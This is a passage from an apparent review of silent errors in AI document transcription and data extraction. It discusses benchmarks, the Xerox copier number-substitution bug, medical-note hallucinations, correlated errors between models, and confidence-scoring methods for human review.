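When TrOCR lost its place, its errors tended to spread. It turned the index entry "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards", which an editor would notice. Qwen's errors usually affected fewer characters and were easier to overlook, as when it modernized "Antient" to "Ancient" or changed "revolting barons" to "revolted barons". In one line of an index, Qwen dropped a name and its page reference, "Vespasian, i. 6.", and kept the words that followed.

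Vesalainen and colleagues advise choosing a system by the kind of error a project can tolerate. They add that a VLM's lower error rate may outweigh the risk of silent changes, even for scholarly editions, as long as editors know what to look for.

### False dates on bank checks

Companies rarely publish their own paperwork because it contains private information, so Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) at the insurer John Hancock generated artificial bank checks for *Beyond Accuracy*. They used a range of systems to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 of the checks.

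Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned valid JSON every time, but with 304 correct dates and 686 false ones. Patel and colleagues explain that the model copied every date-like string on the check. GPT-4.1 did the same less often and returned 337 false dates.

If each of the 750 checks has one correct date, Claude found 304 of them and left at least 446 checks without a correct date. The model must have misread many dates or chosen the wrong one. Copying too many dates can't fully explain the misses, because a model that copied every date would have found nearly all 750.

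Patel and colleagues nevertheless report a recall of 0.99 for Claude's dates. GPT-4.1 had about the same recall, although its precision implies roughly twice as many correct dates. The paper's recall formula therefore seems to count a date as missed only if the model left the field empty. Measured as the share of true dates that appear in the record, Claude's recall was 304/750, or 41%.

Patel and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 more image detail, the required date format and worked examples, among other changes, but its accuracy on dates rose only from about 79% to 81%.

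Fine-tuning on 2,998 checks worked far better, raising a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to an $F_1$ of 0.957 on dates. But when given 400 Indian-style checks from another dataset, this model returned the date "06/05/2024" for every one. All the checks in its training data were from 2024. Because "06/05/2024" is a valid date, a person looking at one record would see nothing odd, but the repetition would be obvious in a list of all the dates. More tests on the original type of check would not have revealed the problem.

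On insurance application forms, GPT-4.1 read 93% of text fields correctly but only 48% of checkboxes and similar fields. Accepting "true" for "yes" raised its overall accuracy by three points, so some of the errors were only differences in wording. A misread checkbox is especially hard to notice because "yes" and "no" are both always valid answers.

### Correct values in the wrong place

*CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 7,093 tasks that includes documents from working systems, describes a type of error called "schema-axis inversion". The model reads the values in a table correctly but attaches them to the wrong row or column headings. For example, a delivery note might show 10 clamps ordered and 8 received, while the model's record shows 8 ordered and 10 received.

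Both numbers are on the page, so a checker who looks only for the number will find it and accept the entry. The checker also has to confirm the row and column. Some metrics have the same weakness. The benchmark's text recognition score, for example, counts matching words wherever they appear, so it would give full marks to a table with swapped columns.

The score for filling in forms is stricter than the recognition score and requires each value to be in the right field. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models on both measures, with 94.0 for recognition and 69.4 for filling in forms. Swapped values probably explain part of the difference, but the two tests also use different documents, and the form-filling test rejects a value if even one character is wrong. Peng and colleagues illustrate swapped values but do not count them.

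The scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday paperwork, because Peng and colleagues removed tasks that even small models solved reliably and kept difficult ones. They also inspected cases in which several leading models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, and removed those where the reference was inconsistent. This gets rid of human mistakes in the reference answers, but if the reviewers wrongly sided with the models, it would also have removed cases in which the models made the same error.

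### Errors on clean pages

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) makes its reference answers more reliable by generating the documents. Language models wrote 1,475 pages as web documents, the correct text and tables came from the same code, and people reviewed the results. Each page has three versions: a clean image, one with simulated damage, and one photographed or otherwise recaptured. The benchmark, PureDocBench, scores text, formulas and tables from 0 to 100 and averages the three scores.

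Across 58 models, simulated damage lowered the average score by 3.3 points and recapture by 11.6. But the average was only about 69 on the clean pages, so poor images explain less than half of the shortfall even for recaptured pages. (The missing 31 points don't mean that 31% of values were wrong, because formulas and table structure count as much as text.) These errors come from clean pages:

| Document | On the page | In the output |
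|---|---|---|
| Bill of lading | Total of USD 426,370.00 | USD 420,370.00 |
| Medical bill | Total of $3,845.00 | No amount in the total row |
| System log | Timeout of 30,000 ms | 300,000 ms |
| Business plan | Conversion rate of 26% | 20% |
| Skills profile | 92 for prototyping | 90, the score for a neighboring skill |

The rest of the output contains evidence of two of these errors. The model that changed the total on the bill of lading correctly copied the same amount in words, so the two amounts in its record do not match. The missing total from the medical bill appears in the next table. The other three values are plausible, and nothing quoted from those pages would show that they are wrong.

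Some errors depended on the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a growth rate of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit page, although the figure was easy to read. It reported the figure correctly from the clean and recaptured versions of the page. A model can therefore get a legible value wrong, and the error may disappear with another image of the same page.

Reviewers found 83 recaptured pages whose text they could not reliably read. Excluding these pages raised scores on recaptured pages by an average of 2.3 points among 51 of the models. Many fields on such pages should be left blank, but a blank earns no credit on a benchmark that expects the original text.

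### Weighting errors by severity

CER gives a missing comma the same weight as a wrong digit in a total. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from LlamaIndex, instead groups errors by how they could affect a reader and specifies how much an error in each class should lower a score out of 100.

| Class | Definition | Example | Required drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead the reader | A wrong value in a form | At least 10 points |
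| Major | Leaves a visible gap | A missing value next to its label | At least 5 points |
| Minor | Preserves the meaning | A typo | 1 to 25 points |
| Benign | Changes only the presentation | 1250 for 1,250 | None |

Dropping a row from an inventory also removes the row's labels and leaves no visible gap, so by these definitions the error should count as critical.

To test a metric, Doulcet and colleagues take a correct transcript and make one change, such as turning $4,200 into $4,700. The metric fails the test if it doesn't score the changed version at least ten points lower than the original. They repeat each change on many pages, because one wrong digit on a long page barely changes a score averaged over the whole page. The tests cover 240 types of error and 90 benign changes.

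They combine the results into one number. If a metric fails a share $c$ of the tests for critical errors, $m$ for major errors, $t$ for minor errors and $b$ for benign changes, then

$$\text{compliance} = 100 - 50c - 30m - 20t - 100b$$

A metric that gives every transcript the same score fails all the error tests and passes all the benign ones, so its compliance is 0. Compliance is also 0 for a metric that takes off ten points for any difference, because it passes the error tests but fails the benign ones.

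Some existing metrics do badly by this standard. LlamaIndex's earlier metric for tables had a compliance of −9.7 and lowered the score for 80% of benign changes. Its earlier metric for formatting had a compliance of −15.5 and lowered the score by the required amount for only 5% of critical errors. The best metric from another benchmark reached 58.2 on tables, but none of the alternatives exceeded 38 in any other area.

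The new metrics scored between 82 and 97. They have an advantage partly because Doulcet and colleagues adjusted them until they did well on these same tests, while other teams had designed their metrics for other purposes. The required drops in score also reflect the developers' own judgment; for example, a metric that took off nine points for a wrong amount would fail.

Much of the improvement comes from a cap on the score. The cap starts at 100 and falls with each error detected. Each page receives the lower of the cap and its ordinary score, so a page with nearly all its content right can't score 99 if it contains a critical error. For tables, adding the cap raised compliance from 50.0 to 87.8.

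One page shows why this matters for fabricated entries. Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that the document doesn't contain. LlamaIndex's earlier text metric gave this output 98.6, the same as an output without the invented table. The new metric gave them 58.7 and 100. (The better output came from LlamaParse, LlamaIndex's own product, which also leads the overall ranking with 90.1 points to 85.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer should be more cautious about that ranking than about the example.)

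The rules don't ensure that worse errors get larger penalties. They may deduct 25 points for a typo and only ten for a changed amount. But the benchmark records the errors separately from the penalties, so a user can change the penalties without running the models again. A warehouse could give a wrong quantity 50 times the weight of a misspelled description, while an archive might penalize changed spelling heavily.

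Doulcet and colleagues also tried a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as the judge. It usually preferred a correct transcript to one with an error, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. They tested only one published prompt, on one page per type of error, so a better prompt might improve the results.

### The copier that changed numbers

Machines silently altered records long before VLMs. In 2013 a company told the German computer scientist David Kriesel that its Xerox copier had changed the numbers on a building plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the scanned copy gave all three as 14.13. In other scans, a 6 had become an 8. Kriesel published his tests as *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013).

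The copier's errors came from image compression, not text recognition. To make files smaller, the software found small patches of the image that looked alike, stored one and reused it in place of the others. When two different numbers looked similar enough, it replaced one with the other. The wrong number was sharp, in the right font and in the right place, so it looked correct.

Someone noticed that a copier had changed numbers because rooms of clearly different sizes had the same area in the copy. Most numbers have no context that would expose such an error, so an invoice number or a dose with a changed digit still looks reasonable. The wrong digits were crisp, so no blurring warned readers to check the original, and they had little reason to suspect that a copier could replace a number. According to Kriesel, the fault had been in Xerox machines for about eight years.

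Xerox first responded that the substitutions could occur at a lower quality setting, and that the machine's settings menu and manual warned about this. An office worker pressing the copy button would probably never have seen the warning. Kriesel then reproduced the errors at higher quality settings too. Xerox confirmed a software bug and released a fix later in August 2013.

The correction could prevent new errors but couldn't repair existing files. Anyone who had thrown away the paper after scanning had nothing to check those files against. This problem is harder with VLMs because their substitutions don't come from a single bug that a developer can find and remove.

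### Omissions and inventions in medical notes

Some clinics use software that drafts a medical note from a recording of the visit. The source is speech instead of an image, but the draft can contain the same kinds of errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians count fabrications and omissions separately in 450 such notes. The team works for Tortus, which sells this kind of software.

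| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

Inventions were more likely than omissions to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that they account for over three quarters of the major errors. A reviewer who only checked whether each sentence of a note was true would have missed the 286 major omissions. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added, and neither is comparable with the human error rates for chart abstraction, which count fields. The notes came from 18 experimental setups, so the rates don't describe any one product in daily use.

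In July 2025, *Fortune* reported an error at a London medical practice that used Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima, to help process records. One patient's summary listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, which he did not have, and a hospital on "Care Road" in "Health City". He found out after being invited to a screening for people with diabetes. A health service representative told *Fortune* that a staff member had noticed the mistake but accidentally saved the original version.

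Human review failed at the last step, after the reviewer had found the error. The false diagnosis came to light because it prompted a letter to the patient, who knew it was wrong. If the software had dropped a real diagnosis of diabetes, the patient would have received no letter, which would have been much harder to notice.

### Why silent errors seldom become incidents

An incident report can prove that a type of error happens outside the laboratory, and can show how the error got past existing checks and what harm followed. The Xerox case did all of this for a fault that few people had thought possible. But incident reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported, and often nobody knows how many records the system made.

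A silent error is reported only if it causes a visible problem, someone traces that problem to the record and then to the model, and that person tells someone outside the organization. Suppose a model records 70 hose clamps instead of 10. Months later, a worker finds 60 fewer than the system lists. Theft, a misplaced box or an earlier miscount could also explain the difference. Correcting the stock figure takes a minute, while finding the original delivery note could take an hour, so the worker will probably just correct the figure.

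The type of error also affects whether anyone notices it. An invented delivery may eventually send someone to look for goods that don't exist, but a dropped delivery leaves extra goods on a shelf, and people rarely search for things the system doesn't list. Reported errors are therefore likely to include too many fabricated entries and too few dropped ones. People will also report absurd errors, such as a hospital in "Health City", more readily than a believable wrong dose.

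A lack of reports is weak evidence that a system is accurate. Suppose one serious error in ten causes a visible problem, people trace one in ten of those problems to the model, and they report one in ten of the errors they trace. Then only one serious error in 1,000 leads to a report. A system that makes 1,000 serious errors a year would average one report a year and have none in 37% of years. A system that makes 100 would have none in 90% of years. The second system makes a tenth as many serious errors, but it is only about two and a half times as likely to go a year without a report.

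## Trials of checking one model against another

Model calls cost far less than typists, so several teams have tried double keying real documents with models instead. They checked whether the models agreed and counted the errors these checks missed.

### Two pairs of models and an expert

Yi's trial, published in May 2026, used two pairs of models to read the *Guides Rosenwald*, French medical directories. The test page, from 1887, lists the name, diploma year, notes, address and consultation hours of 76 doctors, about 380 fields in all. Two people first typed the page without help from any model and resolved the differences between their versions, which gave Yi a reference for scoring.

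Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL then each read the page. Software accepted the fields on which they agreed, and a research assistant fluent in French settled the others by looking at the page. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 went through the same process with a second person. Finally, software compared the two finished versions, and a reviewer settled the remaining differences.

| Stage | Word error rates before | Fields a person settled | Word error rate after |
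|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Qwen | 8.7% and 4.4% | 70 | 3.0% |
| Llama and Grok | 6.9% and 14.1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| Final review | 3.0% and 0.8% | 16 | 0.3% |

The three stages took 186 human decisions. Double keying the page would have meant typing 760 values and then settling the differences.

The final version had two wrong fields, or 0.5%. With so few errors, the true rate for similar pages could be from about 0.06% to 1.9%. Human double entry had a pooled error rate of 0.14%, which is within that range, so the trial can't show whether the method is more accurate.

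The people in the trial also made mistakes. The research assistant accidentally left a whole entry blank, which alone could account for more than a third of the 3.0% word error rate. The assistant's version had a higher character error rate than Qwen's output alone (1.8% compared with 1.4%). The second pair of models was useful partly because it exposed this kind of slip. The final reviewer was supposed to be an independent expert but was the same person who had settled the differences between Llama and Grok.

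Yi then used the method on 105 pages to build a benchmark of 13,595 fields. Over 85% of these passed the first agreement check, but they came from the 60 columns that Yi had kept because the models agreed well on them. On all 210 columns, the two pairs of models had agreed on 80% and 75% of fields. A company that has to process every page should expect agreement rates closer to these. Even on the 60 easier columns, people made about 4,400 decisions, or one for every three fields, because each pair had its own disagreements and the final review added more.

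Yi didn't measure the error rate of the larger benchmark, apart from checking 60 accepted fields. The 0.3% word error rate comes from the single page.

### Two errors where theory predicted almost none

Yi's theory assumes that the models' errors are independent and that people resolve every disagreement correctly. The chance of a wrong field in the final version is then at most the product of the four models' error rates:

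$$0.087 \times 0.044 \times 0.069 \times 0.141 \approx 0.000037$$

For a page of 380 fields, the predicted number of errors is 0.014, or one error in about 70 such pages. Yi found two on one page. If the prediction were right, the chance of finding two or more on a page would be about 1 in 10,000.

In one of the two fields, the printed name is Douvillé, but the accent is so faint that it looks like a speck of dirt. Llama and Grok both wrote "Douville", so software accepted it. Qwen also left out the accent, but Claude omitted the doctor. That disagreement sent the entry to the research assistant, and this was the entry the assistant left blank. The final reviewer then had to choose between a blank and "Douville", and chose "Douville" without noticing the accent.

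The other field contains the word "Taibout", split by a hyphen at the end of a line. Claude and Qwen both wrote "Taitbout", which software accepted. Llama also wrote "Taitbout", but Grok wrote "Taihout". The person who settled that difference saw the page next to both readings, with the differing characters highlighted. This display helps when one reading is right, but here both were wrong, and the person picked "Taitbout". The two finished versions therefore matched, so the final reviewer never saw the field.

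Yi attributes this error to the models misreading the hyphen as a faded letter. A shared language prior may have caused it instead. Yi calls Taibout a surname, but on the page it stands just before the number 83, where the address belongs, and Paris has a rue Taitbout. Three models may have written the street's usual name because they had learned it. Their version would then give the address more accurately, though it departs from what is on the page.

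Human lapses alone can't explain the failed prediction. All four models got both fields wrong, and if their errors were independent, the chance of that happening would be exactly the product of their error rates. Yi's figures for a single pair, however, are compatible with the two known cases. They predict that Claude and Qwen would both be wrong on 1.5 fields, and Llama and Grok on 3.7. The mistake was to assume that the second pair would fail on different fields from the first.

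Yi also used word error rates in a formula that needs field error rates, which makes the prediction too low. If errors are independent, the shares of fields on which the models disagreed imply that field error rates are about 1.3 to 1.5 times the word error rates. Using these rates raises the prediction to between 0.05 and 0.07 wrong fields, still far below two.

### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests

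*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, is the largest study of shared errors. It compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice tests and 71 on another, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

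Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. A team that picks the two best models from two companies will therefore tend to get a pair with similar mistakes. Two models with no known link, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

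Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong option more often than if they picked at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.17 and the least similar pairs scored 0.09. Similarity was based on how well software could compress the models' outputs together. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

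Both studies mostly used text tasks with a few fixed answers. Two models that misread a smudged part number can differ in many more ways, but they also see the same smudge, and a multiple-choice test has no equivalent. The studies therefore cannot provide a rate for inventories or forms.

### Shared mistakes on documents

Direct measurements on documents are fewer and much smaller. In *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR*, Chung and Wang (2026) tested three systems on 753 images of single words in Manchu, a language of the Qing empire. Two were VLMs, Llama 3.2 and Pixtral, and the third was a small recognizer with no pretrained language model. The systems misread 28, 32 and 34 words. If their errors were independent, the expected number of words misread by all three would be about 0.05. All three misread seven words, and they gave the same wrong answer on six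 of those.

Checking one system against the others still helped a lot. The best system alone got 28 words wrong (3.7%). All three systems agreed on 686 words, of which six (0.9%) were wrong. If a person settled the other 67 words correctly, only those six errors would remain. A majority vote without human help left 13. The result may depend on the systems' training, since all three learned from the same collections of word images. The test also supplied each word cut out of its page, so no system could skip a line or add one.

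The result was less encouraging when models extracted data from published studies. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the PDFs of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery. Each model filled in 48 fields per study. GPT-5.2 got 25 of the 384 fields wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong, not counting partly correct answers. Both were wrong on 15 fields, which is 60% of GPT-5.2's errors and about 11 times as many as expected if the two models' errors were independent.

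Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report whether the two models' wrong answers matched. If the wrong answers always matched, and the partly correct ones did too, an agreement check would have accepted 358 fields with 15 wrong, or 4.2%. Gemini alone got 5.5% wrong, so adding the second model would have lowered the error rate among accepted fields only slightly. They also state that at least one model was fully correct for 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their table give 339 fields, or 88.3%. In the other 45, a person choosing between the two answers would have had no fully correct option.

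Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro for 22 facts about each of 91 articles on AI for brain scans. All four gave the same answer for 46% of items. Of those answers, 14.2% didn't match the reference exactly, and 4.7% were still wrong after reviewers accepted differences in wording.

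Unanimous answers were wrong more often on more complex questions. By exact matching, 3.4% were wrong for simple questions, 27% for moderately complex questions, and 62% (13 of 21) for complex ones. Differences in the wording of longer answers may explain part of this increase, but a vague question can also lead all four models to misinterpret it in the same way, as it can with human abstractors. The models all worked from the same OCR transcript of each article, so they would also have shared any mistakes in it.

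The trials can be compared by how often every model was wrong:

| Trial | Items | All wrong if errors were independent | All wrong in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, four models | 380 fields | 0.014 | At least 2 |
| Chung and Wang, three systems | 753 words | 0.05 | 7 |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues, two models | 384 fields | 1.4 | 15 |
| Sanlier and colleagues, four models | 1,994 items | About 2 | At least 43 |

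Multiplying the models' error rates, as if their errors were independent, underestimates how often they all fail on the same item by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The factor tends to be larger with more models, because each additional error rate makes the prediction smaller, while the hard items stay hard for every model. The average correlation between two systems' errors works out at 0.27 for the Manchu words and 0.63 for the surgery fields.

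Mistakes in the reference can inflate these figures. If the person who prepared the reference misread a number, two models that read it correctly both count as wrong. In the surgery trial, two medical students prepared the reference and a resident checked it. The resident also graded the models' answers and knew which answers came from a model.

Calling the same model again is usually a weaker check than calling a different model, as in the click test by Shi and colleagues. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on invoices and order forms, where a model often returned the same wrong value in all five attempts.

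Two calls may differ more if they are given different tasks. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) uses one call to request each field by name and another to scan the document and list whatever values it finds. The first tends to invent values for absent fields, while the second tends to miss inconspicuous ones. Of the fields with the highest confidence scores, 99.1% were correct, compared with 73.3% of all fields. But the scores also used OCR, image quality and other inputs, so the result doesn't show how much the two calls contributed.

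### Scoring partial agreement

An exact comparison treats a missing comma and a different price as equal disagreements. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, instead score how similar several models' transcripts are. For two transcripts $i$ and $j$, the similarity is

$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance between } i \text{ and } j}{\text{length of the longer one}}$$

They calculate this similarity at successive positions in the text, convert the similarities into shares that add to 1, and take the entropy of those shares, $-\sum p \log p$. A transcript's score is its average entropy against all the others. Low entropy is supposed to mean that the models agree and are probably right.

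The formula as printed doesn't quite do this. In the paper's example, one reading has similarities of 1, 0.86 and 1 with a set of three readings that includes itself, which gives an entropy of 1.096. Three identical readings would give 1.099, so perfect agreement gets a worse score. The software in the experiments may calculate something different, because the results do follow agreement. For most of the 210 models tested, the answers that passed a stricter threshold were more accurate.

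When the score is low, the system merges the transcripts, giving more weight to those closest to the others. When it is high, the page goes to a stronger VLM, which sees the image and all the earlier transcripts. On OCRBench, a text-reading test with a maximum score of 1,000, the best single model scored 888, merging alone scored 902, and merging plus the stronger model scored 907. Merging therefore accounted for 14 of the 19 points gained. Only 7.3% of inputs went to the stronger model, and its readings are not independent, since it may copy errors from the earlier transcripts.

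The paper's main claim about error detection is that its agreement method improves $F_1$ by 42.1% over using a VLM as a judge. People scored 1,000 PDF pages for how well a transcript matched the page. The judge scored each transcript by comparing it with the page. In the agreement method, the same VLM made its own transcript of the page, and software compared it with the transcript being checked. $F_1$ measures how well each method sorted the pages into four quality bands.

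| Model | $F_1$ as a judge | $F_1$ by agreement | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 39.8 | 51.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 36.1 | 51.3 | 42.1% |

The 42.1% applies only to the smallest model, which was the worst judge. Agreement did better overall than judging with all three models, but the two larger models were better at recognizing the best pages as judges. For GPT-4o, $F_1$ on those pages was 72 as a judge and 57 by agreement. A company needs that ability to accept good pages automatically. Agreement was better at picking out the bad pages, so it would be more useful for choosing which pages to scan again. All three models are old, and a current VLM might be a much better judge.

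Scores for whole pages have the same weakness as CER, since one different digit in a price barely changes them. For an inventory or a form, software should compare the models' outputs field by field and treat any difference in a number as a disagreement.

### Pairing a VLM with traditional OCR

If two VLMs make the same mistakes partly because they share a language prior, a reader without a strong prior should be a better check on a VLM than a second VLM. A traditional engine would be unlikely to reproduce the fluent wording that changed the facts in the VLM output Gardella and colleagues studied, or the stray formatting codes and switches to another script that Karamolegkou and colleagues found only with VLMs. The mismatch would send the field to a person.

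Traditional OCR can also disagree with VLMs far too often. Yi recommends combining the two in principle but used only VLMs, because the OCR output in early tests was too noisy for a useful comparison. At the median word error rates in the Uruguayan archive (5% for the best VLM and 25% for the best traditional engine), the two would agree on about 71% of single-word fields and only 36% of three-word fields if their errors were independent. People would have to settle most of the longer fields, and nearly all of these disagreements would involve an OCR error.

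Training the recognizer on similar material can reduce the noise. The small Manchu recognizer got 64% of words right when Chung and Wang trained it on artificial images, and 96% when they used about 20,000 images of real printed words. It was then as accurate as the best VLMs and took about 8 milliseconds per word instead of roughly two seconds. A business with years of checked delivery notes from the same suppliers could train a recognizer in a similar way. But all three systems still got the same seven words wrong, so a different design doesn't make the errors independent.

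Software can also use noisy OCR without requiring an exact match for every field. Jin and colleagues search the OCR text for each value that the VLM reports and treat a missing value as a strong sign of error. The OCR text contained between 85% and 98% of the values, depending on the model and the type of document. Where they find a match, they also measure how closely the OCR and VLM readings agree.

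In this search, software starts from the record and checks it against the source, so it can flag an invented batch number but not a dropped line or a real value in the wrong row. To find dropped lines, the software would have to start from the OCR text and look for lines with no entry in the record. Headings and addresses would cause false alarms, but an unmatched line with a part number and a quantity would be well worth checking.

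Jin and colleagues could approve more fields from real invoices when they added a second VLM to these OCR checks. They aimed for at most 10% errors among approved fields. A score based on OCR, image quality, layout and format rules let them approve 39% to 43% of fields, and adding the second VLM raised this to 49%. Some of the increase came from choosing the better of two conflicting values, not from agreement between the models. An error limit of 10% is far too loose for most records. At a 5% limit, they could approve 28% of fields with the second VLM and about 21% without it.

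The largest trial that combines OCR with a VLM is *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026). It covers two editions of a directory of American doctors, each with about 140,000 to 150,000 entries. One method used a rule-based script to split the text from a commercial OCR service into entries. Another used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the names and towns in the same OCR text and then read the other details from the page images. A third combined the two results. Dahl and colleagues compared all three with a version that a company had double-keyed in 2022.

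| 1921 edition, 124,167 typed entries | Typed entries not found | Entries with no typed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Script on OCR text | 3,169 | 4,103 |
| Gemini | 7,284 | 7,312 |
| Both combined | 2,135 | 2,445 |

Combining the methods left a third fewer missing entries than using the script alone. If their misses had been independent, only about 190 entries would have been missing from both. The actual number was much larger, partly because both methods depended on the same OCR text. If the OCR service skipped a line, neither the script nor Gemini's search for names could find the doctor listed on it.

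Some of the misses may come from the typists' errors. The software linked entries mainly by page and exact name, so if the typists misspelled a name, the entry counts as missing from every method's output. The typists also worked from poorer scans, so some of the 2,445 entries without a typed counterpart could be real doctors the typists left out, while others could be misread or invented. Dahl and colleagues plan to check the disagreements against the page images. Until then, the figures measure only agreement with the typists. Doctors missed by both the machines and the typists don't appear in any of these counts.

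The OCR service and Gemini together cost about €0.03 per page, compared with €14.70 for double keying, although the first figure leaves out programming and review. At that price, a project could pay for a second OCR engine and not show its text to the VLM. A VLM that sees the OCR text may copy its errors, as the tests with doctored contract transcripts suggest, and a match between the two is then weak evidence that either is correct.

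## Trials of confidence scores, automatic rules and human review

A company can also look for errors without paying for a second full reading. Software can use the model's uncertainty, the arithmetic on an invoice and the position of a value on the page to choose which fields a person should check.

### Confidence scores

The simplest score is *token probability*, the average probability the model gave to the tokens in a value. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence. *Repeated sampling* means prompting for the same field several times, with some randomness, and counting how often the answers match.

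Researchers usually judge confidence scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and scoring every correct value above every wrong one gives 1.

| Test | Token probability | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Combined score |
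|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, invoices | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Jin and colleagues, real invoices | – | 0.70–0.74 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91 |
| Same, artificial invoices | – | 0.60–0.61 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Same, advertising orders | – | 0.55–0.60 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.92–0.93 |

The combined scores come from classifiers that the researchers trained on labeled fields. The classifiers use clues such as image sharpness, the value's position on the page, and how well the value matches the text from an OCR engine.

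Token probability is a weak signal partly because it depends on both how an entry looks and how predictable it is. For the smudged quantity that could be 10, 40 or 70, the model may give 10 a probability of 90% only because of the rows above. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a handwriting recognizer for Old Nepali manuscripts made 941 token errors, and flagging the tokens it was uncertain about caught only 236 of them. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so some companies can't use them at all.

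Repeated sampling misses any error that the model makes every time. It is also coarse, since five attempts give only six possible scores.

These weaknesses matter most when a company wants to approve fields automatically. Jin and colleagues allowed at most 10% errors among approved fields. Within that limit, they could approve 0.1% to 7% of fields using stated confidence and at most 0.4% using repeated sampling. Too many wrong values had top scores, so requiring a higher score didn't help. The combined scores let them approve 39% to 71% of fields.

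The classifier relied most on layout. For each page, the software finds up to 50 earlier pages with a similar arrangement of text and checks whether the value is in the field's usual position relative to its label. In one case, Gemini gave a page's print date as the invoice date with a stated confidence of 94%, while the combined score was 8%. The layout check helps least with the first form from a new supplier, when there are no similar pages to compare.

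A score can rank fields well and still give misleading percentages. A score is *calibrated* if about 90% of the fields that score 90% are correct. Kumar's combined score was off by about 20 percentage points on average, and a correction fitted on separate labeled fields reduced the average error to 3 points.

The 99.1% accuracy that Kumar reports for the highest-scoring fields can't be right. Those fields made up 80% of the total, so at that accuracy at least 79% of all fields would have been correct. Only 73% were, so the group's accuracy was at most 92%. The test also had only 267 fields, too few to rank the three simple scores.

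A language model can also judge the finished record, as in Hwang and colleagues' filter for fabricated values. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes Cleanlab's commercial method for doing this with text documents. Goh and Mueller found that a judge that gives one verdict on a whole record overlooks mistakes in some fields, while a judge that has to score every field at once gives each one too little attention. They therefore combine five language-model calls with different instructions.

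One of their document scores is the harmonic mean of the field scores:

$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}$$

If 19 fields in a record score 0.99 and one scores 0.03, the ordinary average is 0.94 and the record looks safe. The harmonic mean is 0.38, so the record goes to a human reviewer.

### Probes that predict errors

A model's internal values may contain signs of uncertainty that don't show up in its output. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect these signs and used the results to decide when a model should abstain.

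One study tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, on questions about text in images and video. At each layer, it averaged the model's internal values over the answer's tokens and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether the answer was right. The five probes that did best on separate validation data then voted on each answer. These probes tended to come from the middle layers of the model, not the final ones.

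The four datasets covered varied reading tasks, charts and maps, photographs of scenes and documents, and first-person video. *Abstention accuracy* is the share of cases in which a method kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The table gives plain averages over both models and all datasets. For the last column, the researchers trained or tuned each method on one dataset and tested it on the others.

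| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal values | 74% | 61% |
| VLM trained to judge answers | 69% | 63% |
| Repeated sampling | 68% | 68% |
| Token probability | 66% | – |
| Stated confidence | 53% | – |
| Telling the model to say "I don't know" | 47% | – |

Yao and colleagues report a 7.6% gain over the best alternative, but the gain in these averages is 4.4 percentage points, or about 6%. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because withholding every answer can score well when a model is usually wrong. For Qwen on video, withholding every answer would score 63%, compared with 74% for the probes.

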